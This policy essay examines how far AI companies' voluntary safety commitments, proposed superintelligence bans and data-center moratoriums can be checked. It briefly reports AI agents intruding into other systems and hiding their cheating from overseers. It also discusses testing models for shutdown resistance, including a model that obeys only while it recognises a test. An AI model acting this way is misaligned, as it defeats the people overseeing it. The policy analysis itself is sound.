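Anyone could check the framework promise because it called for a specific document by a set date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), ten months after the deadline. Ten of the twelve were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

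Some companies could easily keep the promise they made at the Seoul summit. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted in 2023, before the summit. A weak framework was enough to meet the deadline, and it is also enough to comply with SB 53.

The last promise in the table is the most ambitious, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. The Seoul text says it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not require that anyone outside the company be able to do so.

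### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well all 16 signatories had kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had an insider threat programme. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.

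The companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because Palantir has a score of zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. Rewarding outsiders for reporting problems had the next-lowest average, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

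A company could score zero on an item because it had done nothing or because it had published no evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A score of 53 percent therefore does not mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but such reports are also good advertising, so companies might have published them anyway.

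Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 percent on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for vague promises to companies that had taken some constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from investigators.

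Two of the researchers scored every company separately, then compared their scores. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. If they had assigned points at random, at the same overall rate, they would have agreed about half the time. So even after the researchers had turned the promises into yes-or-no questions, two trained readers with the same documents often disagreed about whether a company had kept a promise. They settled these disagreements by discussion.

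They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing to say what they have done. The public statement could stay short, with the details in an appendix.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting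 20 percent.

This was strong evidence that the team had received less than it expected, but critics could not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise. Only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not received. The promise also set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have given the work very little at first and still kept its word by July 2027.

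The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 chips by then, it had committed 20,000 chips' worth of computing to the problem. Once it had a million chips, that would be 2 percent of the total.

A group of senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company answered that it was committed to devoting at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety company-wide. This was a different promise, because "safety" covers much more than the problem the team had worked on, including work any company would do to make its products fit to sell. Neither version came with figures that outsiders could check, and OpenAI faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

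### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In June, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company for breaking its promises. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments.

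The critics had good evidence here, since the release and the reports both had public dates and no one needed inside knowledge of the company. But neither text said when a report was due. In the White House commitments, companies promise reports for "all new significant model public releases", and in the Seoul text they affirm only that they will "publicly report" on their models.

Google first answered that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model was ready for general use. By then it had opened the model to free users of its chatbot, which most people would have called a public release. Google later told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. It also said the institute had received the model only after the March release.

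Google published its report late by any ordinary standard, and releasing the model first defeated much of the purpose of telling the public about its risks. Whether it broke the commitments depends on what counts as a release and how long a company may take to report. The parliamentarians evidently saw this problem. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model. If Google had agreed to all this, its critics could have settled the next dispute by checking the release and report dates against the timetable.

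Governments have also had trouble with companies' promises of access to their models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) says that four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. The public had to learn this from a journalist, although the institute knew whether it had received a model.

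### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version without that commitment. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

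Anyone could compare the two versions, so no one disputed what Anthropic had removed. But the company could remove a promise without breaking it, because it had reserved the right to amend its policy, and critics could not show that it had reached the point at which the old version required a pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made its original promise in 2023. That promise was valuable to the public mainly because it seemed to apply even when pausing would hurt the company.

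Anthropic had also agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach as long as they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did, so it is hard to say whether the new policy violates that promise.

A company can abandon its own policy more easily than a country can leave a treaty. A country can withdraw from the 1963 test ban only if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must give the other parties three months' notice. Anthropic could replace its policy on the day it announced the change. Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some of their training in 2026 after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but the companies themselves decided when to stop and when to start again.

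### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

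1. Controls that monitor what its models can do, including in cybersecurity and biology, and keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

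An outsider can check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but the accord sets no standard for how good the controls must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

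At first the accord had no deadlines either. Officials and the companies set some when they met on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association.

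These deadlines make the accord much easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023. A reporter could ask six companies on 1 January to name their auditors. The auditors' findings would be harder to check, because their reports go to the board under the accord and none of the deadlines is for publishing them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Seventeen days before the accord, Amodei and Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before release, too late to catch problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who sees only the model also cannot tell whether the company's monitoring works or how staff respond to an alarm.

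On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

OpenAI followed a month later with four groups:

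- Apollo Research would put six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire would examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

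In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several AI safety researchers said that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

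Altman's promise of "employee-like access" proved fairly easy to check despite sounding vague. Everyone knows roughly what an employee can do, so critics could point to what was missing. By that test, OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. Mowshowitz (2026) reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although he welcomed the programme and thought it plausibly satisfied the White House accord, which asks only for an independent evaluator.

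The critics knew what was missing because the evaluators could publish their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of an evaluation an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers may then learn that evidence is missing but not what it was.

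Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but one of the three said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

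### Can a vague promise become law?

The best defence of voluntary promises is that they make laws easier to pass later. The White House presented its 2023 text as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When the companies signed in Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said their agreement on basic standards "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation" (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the commitments, but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

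Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments and later became a legal requirement in California. A few companies began publishing them in September 2023, sixteen promised to do so the following May, and California's SB 53 made published plans binding in 2025. Legislators could require something that most large developers already did, which is much easier than imposing a new duty on a hostile industry. Demanding exact terms in 2023 might have led fewer companies to sign, or prevented any agreement.

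But governments can also use a voluntary promise as a reason to wait. Computer Weekly asked the British government in 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

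Only some of the promises have also become law. The state laws require companies to publish a plan but not to hold back a model that is too dangerous, and Anthropic has since weakened its own promise to hold back such models. Legislators can build on a vague promise, but companies have the most reason to stay vague about the commitments that would cost them the most.

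## Bans on superintelligence and other capability red lines

Under the voluntary commitments, each AI company decides how much danger is too much. Other campaigners want governments to ban the dangerous result itself, usually superintelligence, no matter who builds it or how. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the idea of a ban goes back to debates early this century, when thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that AI able to improve itself could rapidly exceed human oversight.

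A ban of this kind directly prohibits what people are afraid of. "Don't build a machine that could take over" needs no explanation, unlike a cap of 10²⁴ operations. The ban also doesn't become outdated as a compute cap does, because it forbids a machine that outthinks everyone whether training it took 10²⁷ operations or 10²².

The difficulty is that someone has to recognise the forbidden machine, preferably before it exists.

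### Two appeals in 2025

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people had signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI capabilities and uses to forbid outright, and to make these red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

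The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments, but the organisers suggested some. Several would forbid a use of AI, such as putting it in control of nuclear weapons or letting it pose as a human. Others would forbid an ability, such as an AI being able to copy itself without permission. Members of the public could help to check the rule on impersonation, since anyone who discovers that a caller was a machine has seen the rule broken, but they could not check what software runs inside a nuclear command centre. The deadline is the easiest part to check, because anyone can see on 1 January 2027 whether an agreement exists. Governments could still meet it by choosing only red lines that none of them wanted to cross.

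A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In one sentence, they called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably". The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

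Neither condition comes with a way to tell whether it has been met. A government could measure scientific consensus by surveying researchers, asking national academies or appointing a panel, and these methods might give different answers. If 80 percent of researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, but most of those who study loss of control were in the other 20 percent, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus. Many of the best-informed researchers also work for the companies that want to build superintelligence.

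Pollsters can at least measure public buy-in, but the result depends on how they word the question. In 1982 large majorities of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but not when pollsters mentioned a Soviet advantage. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. If most Americans approved of superintelligence and most Indians did not, the Americans could hardly build it without exposing India to the same danger.

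These gaps matter less than they would in the prohibition itself, because the ban stays in force until those who want to build superintelligence show that both conditions hold. But a government eager to lift the ban could appoint a panel and commission a poll likely to favor lifting it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They changed the definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the first version. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their press release, gives the second.

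| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people, the system can | "match or exceed" them | exceed them |
| Across | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Or it is able to | disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government | destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

A system needs to meet only one of the two tests, its ability compared with people or its power to do harm.

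The first version might have banned products already on sale. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI generally means AI that equals human reasoning, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses it, but the word "match" in the bill's summary made its definition of superintelligence cover both. If Brockman was right, Astra would have been banned under the summary published that day. Older models might have been too, since they could already write, translate, program and answer exam questions as well as many people, which is arguably "a broad range".

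The second version is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, and it is much easier to argue that Astra falls outside it. Ganglani (2026), a software engineer, says in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no current model meets the definition, because the best of them still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. But a model could fail at many such tasks and still exceed people in most domains.

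To apply the definition, a regulator would have to decide which people to compare the model with. Suppose examiners test a model in 20 domains, and it beats an average adult in 16 of them, a typical professional in 9 and the best experts in 3. It is superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the other two. The result also depends on how the examiners divide the domains. If medicine is one of the 9 domains where the model beats professionals, and the examiners split it into four specialities in which the model also wins, the score becomes 12 out of 23. The same model, with the same abilities, now exceeds professionals in most domains.

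*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the bill's text, gives the phrase as most domains "or tasks". That would be a third way to count, since a lawyer's work is one domain but includes hundreds of tasks.

The harm-based test avoids these comparisons. Ganglani points out that a narrow model could meet it without being generally intelligent, for example by designing a pathogen. In the 23 September version, Sanders and Casar dropped the word "undermining", which might have covered a chatbot that was good at spreading false rumours about an election. But nobody can safely test whether a machine could overthrow the government, so examiners would have to infer it from smaller tests and might disagree.

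### Precursor characteristics

The bill also covers less capable systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the two also wanted to ban systems with abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands" when they first announced the bill.

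Accounts of the bill differ on what would happen to such a system. Roll Call describes a ban. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The press release says the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model after removing those capabilities. The difference matters because existing models already show some of these characteristics. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their instructions, according to Axios. If the capacity to deceive is enough for a ban, the bill would prohibit systems that companies were running months before it existed.

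Self-modification is just as hard to define. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Ganglani notes that software that automatically tunes a model's training settings is already a weak form of this. In the sponsors' press release, Casar describes the danger as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". A company could argue that it complied as long as one engineer approved each change, even if the engineer no longer understood the changes.

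### The pause, the charter and the penalties

The easiest part of the bill to check is its temporary pause on "advanced AI", which Stan reports means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The European Union's threshold is the same figure, but the bill uses it as a cap. The sponsors wanted to ban a result permanently, but they defined the pause, which would take effect immediately, by the amount of computation used in training.

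The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Outsiders could see whether the department had published rules. "Fully staffed" is an odder condition, because large government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would prolong the pause. To end the pause, a president could keep the department small and fill its posts quickly.

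After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. This improves on a rule that applies only at release, because a company could not build a system in secret and ask for approval once it was finished. But the bill leaves the department to write the standards.

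Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, and that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company that broke the law could lose its permission to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. Certain decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

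Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A prosecutor in a nuclear case can show the jury enriched uranium or bomb parts, but a jury in a superintelligence case would have to decide whether a model exceeded people in most domains. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so an executive could argue that the company's own experts sincerely believed the model was not superintelligent. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell ordinary people what it forbids, and they are more likely to insist on clear wording when the penalties are severe.

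Some employees of the affected companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill was still in committee in early November and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could veto a new version.

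### The British bill

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law.

ControlAI's definition covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Examiners would have to judge whether a system could defeat or evade the police, the army or a regulator, but not whether it was more intelligent than an average adult or a Nobel laureate. The verbs differ greatly in strength, since many criminals circumvent the authorities without neutralising them. The condition about serious damage to national security excludes minor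 cases, but examiners would still have to predict what a system could do in a conflict that had not happened.

The bill would also restrict precursors, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. In his speech to parliament, Sobel described superintelligence as capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". Laboratories can test for these abilities more easily than for the ability to defeat the British state.

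### A breach that courts discover too late

Lawyers who have worked for technology companies object to bans defined by outcome because a court can enforce a rule only when someone shows that a defendant has broken it. If the law forbids AI that could cause human extinction, the only conclusive proof is extinction. Before that, the company's lawyers can argue that its model isn't capable enough to fall under the ban, and the prosecutor has no measurement to contradict them. The American bill has this weakness too, since one of the duties it gives the department is to supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. Someone would already have built it by then, and officials might be unable to destroy a machine that could disempower humanity.

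Laws against other dangers usually forbid a step that comes before the harm. Drunk-driving laws, for example, limit the alcohol in a driver's blood, so police can act before the driver hits somebody. The same lawyers therefore want campaigners to name the thresholds and abilities they would prohibit.

Campaigners can answer that a slogan doesn't need the detail of a statute. Americans who campaigned for a ban on "assault weapons" did not put the technical details on their signs, and Congress supplied them in 1994. The law named particular guns, banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds, and defined other assault rifles by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. This defence is fair as long as the campaign can give legislators the details when they ask, but "anything that leads to extinction" doesn't provide them.

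The 1994 law also shows the risk of banning the wrong features. It banned semi-automatic rifles with detachable magazines if they had two or more listed features. Manufacturers removed the bayonet mount and the flash suppressor and went on selling much the same rifle. The features were easy to check but had little to do with how many people a gunman could shoot. The limit on magazine size was more relevant, because a gunman who has to stop and reload is easier to tackle.

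### Measuring the precursors

Banning precursors could make a ban on superintelligence workable if, as with the magazine limit, inspectors can measure them and they matter to the danger. Resisting shutdown seems a good candidate. Testers can give a model a task, order it to stop and record whether it stops.

Whether testers catch a model resisting shutdown depends on how many tests they run. Suppose a model resists one in every 1,000 shutdown orders, at random. The chance of seeing it resist at least once in *n* tests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for 100 tests, 63 percent for 1,000, and almost 100 percent for 10,000. If the law forbids any system *able* to resist shutdown, the same model would probably be judged legal after 100 tests and almost certainly illegal after 10,000, so developers would have a reason to test as little as possible. A law could avoid this by fixing the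 number of tests and the highest acceptable rate of resistance, but someone would have to justify that rate, and a model that recognised the test could obey shutdown orders until it was over.

A model's help with weapons is harder to measure. To measure "uplift", or how much better people do with a model than without it, researchers have to compare two groups. If 10 percent of novices complete a laboratory task using a search engine and 15 percent do so with the model's help, they need about 680 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few laboratories could run a trial of that size for each new model. The regulator would also have to decide whether an increase of five percentage points was too much.

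The precursor to superintelligence that is easiest to check may be a model copying itself to another computer without permission, since the copy is either there or not. But an ability like this shows only that a model could be hard to contain, not that it is smarter than people, and a superintelligent system might never copy itself in a test.

Banning precursors such as deception or self-modification would make a ban on superintelligence easier to enforce, but it would also change what the ban forbids. Someone who signs a petition against superintelligence may have in mind a machine nobody has built, while a ban on precursors could take away products they use at work. Supporters who believe today's models are already too dangerous will welcome that, but others may feel they agreed to something else.

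### Standards instead of a definition

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticised the *Statement on Superintelligence* as too vague to turn into policy. He set aside the problem of defining superintelligence and objected mainly that nobody can show it is safe without doing much of the research needed to build it. Some institution, probably under government control, would have to be allowed to do that research, and he feared that this would concentrate power.

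In a debate with Ball, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered the complaint about definitions by arguing that the law does not need to define superintelligence or even mention it. Governments can set safety standards and require companies to show that their systems meet them, as they do with medicines without legally defining a catastrophic drug. Under such standards, he said, no company could build a superintelligent machine unless it showed that it would keep control of it.

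This removes the argument about whether a model beats people in 12 domains out of 23, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. But regulators would still need a way to decide which developers have to produce this evidence. The obvious measure is training compute, which is flawed. They would also need a test of whether a system can be controlled, which nobody has yet. Until they had one, a strict regulator would approve nothing, while a lenient one would approve nearly everything. Tegmark would accept a regulator that approved nothing. The standard would then work as a ban, and the public could check it by looking at whether any such system had a licence.

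Other critics oppose even a well-drafted ban. Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, called the Sanders–Casar bill "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, that many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that China would not stop just because the United States did. His point about lost benefits is stronger against the pause than against the ban, because the pause would stop work on all models above 10²⁵ operations, most of which are far from being able to disempower humanity. Casar says that he is excited about medical breakthroughs too, and that the bill would not pause all AI.

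The argument about China depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The first country to build one would gain an enormous advantage if it could control the system, but winning the race would offer no protection if nobody could. Sanders wants an international ban and cites Reagan's 1987 nuclear treaty with Gorbachev as a precedent. That treaty abolished missiles that inspectors could find and count, so an agreement on AI would probably also need to limit something countable, such as training compute.

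### A new name for AI

Until September 2026, people could at least tell from the word "superintelligence" that the ban was not about ordinary chatbots. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would replace "artificial" with "super" in its documents, because "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order to make the change, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government's new Super Intelligence Force coordinates its policy on AI in general, as MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* explains. The Justice Department has added a Super Intelligence Task Force.

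The new name would matter less in court than in a campaign, because a bill can define its own terms. In the government's vocabulary, "ban superintelligence" now means banning all AI, including predictive text. When Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", a listener could not tell whether he was rejecting the ban or praising the industry. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that most publications have refused to adopt the new term. Campaigners can therefore still use the old meaning with most readers, though they may have to explain it first.

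## Moratoriums on data-center construction

On 25 March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building new AI data centers anywhere in the United States. Data centers are much easier to recognise than superintelligence, which Sanders proposed to ban a few months later. Officials would have to agree on what superintelligence is before they could enforce that ban.

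Data centers are the closest equivalent to missile silos among the things campaigners have asked governments to limit in AI. They stay in one place, take a long time to build and are visible from the road, so residents can see for themselves whether construction has stopped. Their owners usually need permits, which are often public records, and have to ask a utility in advance for a connection of a certain size.

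### The federal bill

The sponsors' summary of the bill, *Section by Section*, defines an AI data center as a site that meets either of two tests. The first is use for "the development or operation of AI models at scale". The second is a peak load above 20 megawatts, combined with either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling.

An inspector could apply the second test with a connection agreement and a tour of the building, without knowing what the computers were doing. But that test would also cover a large site that streams films or stores bank records. The first test covers only AI but has no numerical threshold, so a company and a regulator could disagree about what "at scale" means.

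Twenty megawatts is enough to train very large AI models. It would supply roughly 20,000 H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about five months. Without the vaguer first test, a company could train such models at a site built just under the limit.

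The bill would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". It is not clear whether this covers installing new chips in an existing building. If it doesn't, companies could keep adding computing power in the buildings they already have. A ban that did cover new chips would require someone to decide whether replacing a broken chip with a faster one is a repair or an upgrade, as the designers of the nuclear freeze had to decide about missile parts.

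The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that expressly ended it. Anyone could see whether Congress had done so, but the sponsors also list what the law must contain:

- government approval of AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective"
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and to share the wealth it creates
- protection against higher electricity bills and damage to the environment
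- a local right to approve or reject each data center
- union labor for construction, and no public subsidies

Some of these conditions, such as preventing job losses, would be hard to verify. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

To address the objection that other countries would race ahead, the bill would ban exports of American AI chips to any country without comparable protections. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the whole package is meant to slow AI down so that democracy has "a chance to catch up". Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, predicted the bill would limit internet capacity, destroy hundreds of thousands of jobs and raise costs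 for families. The warning about internet capacity has some merit, because the 20-megawatt test applies whether or not a data center is used for AI.

### New York, Seattle and Texas

Congress has not passed the bill, but more than 100 communities had already enacted their own moratoriums when Sanders announced it. The larger pauses that followed differ in what they stop.

| | Size limit | What stops | For how long | Main exemptions |
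|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle (9 June 2026) | Over 20 megavolt-amperes, or about 20 megawatts | City applications for new data centers | One year, with a possible six-month extension | Existing sites, which may expand |
| New York (14 July 2026) | 50 megawatts or more | Some state environmental permits | Until the state finishes an environmental review, expected within a year | Sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care; applications already complete |
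| Texas (3 August 2026) | None announced | Grid connections and, from 21 September, state environmental permits | Until the state finishes an audit | None announced |

New York was the first state to impose a pause. In May Governor Kathy Hochul had ruled out "a flat-out moratorium", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026), but two months later she announced one and made it central to her re-election campaign. Her press release, published as WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a moratorium on new data centers, but the order is narrower. It does not affect local permits, so a company that needs no discretionary permit from the state's environmental department may be able to build, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order also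 sets no deadline for the review, although the governor promised it would take no more than a year.

The definition has other loopholes. Mondaq's *New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes it as covering facilities "located on the same site or contiguous sites", so a developer can't avoid the moratorium by dividing one campus into several buildings. But two 49-megawatt sites a few miles apart would each fall below the limit. An AI company might also claim the exemption for research, since training a new model is arguably research. The state presumably had universities in mind.

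On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a stricter rule, a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, prefers the governor's version. As of 23 November, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

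Four companies had asked about building five data centers in Seattle with a combined demand of up to 369 megawatts. The council voted 9 to 0 for a pause on new data centers, according to Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026). But GeekWire reports that each of the city's roughly 30 existing data centers may still expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes. If all of them did, they would add about 600 megavolt-amperes, more than the five projects that prompted the moratorium. That is unlikely within a year, but the exemption shows how a limit on new data centers can still allow existing ones to grow.

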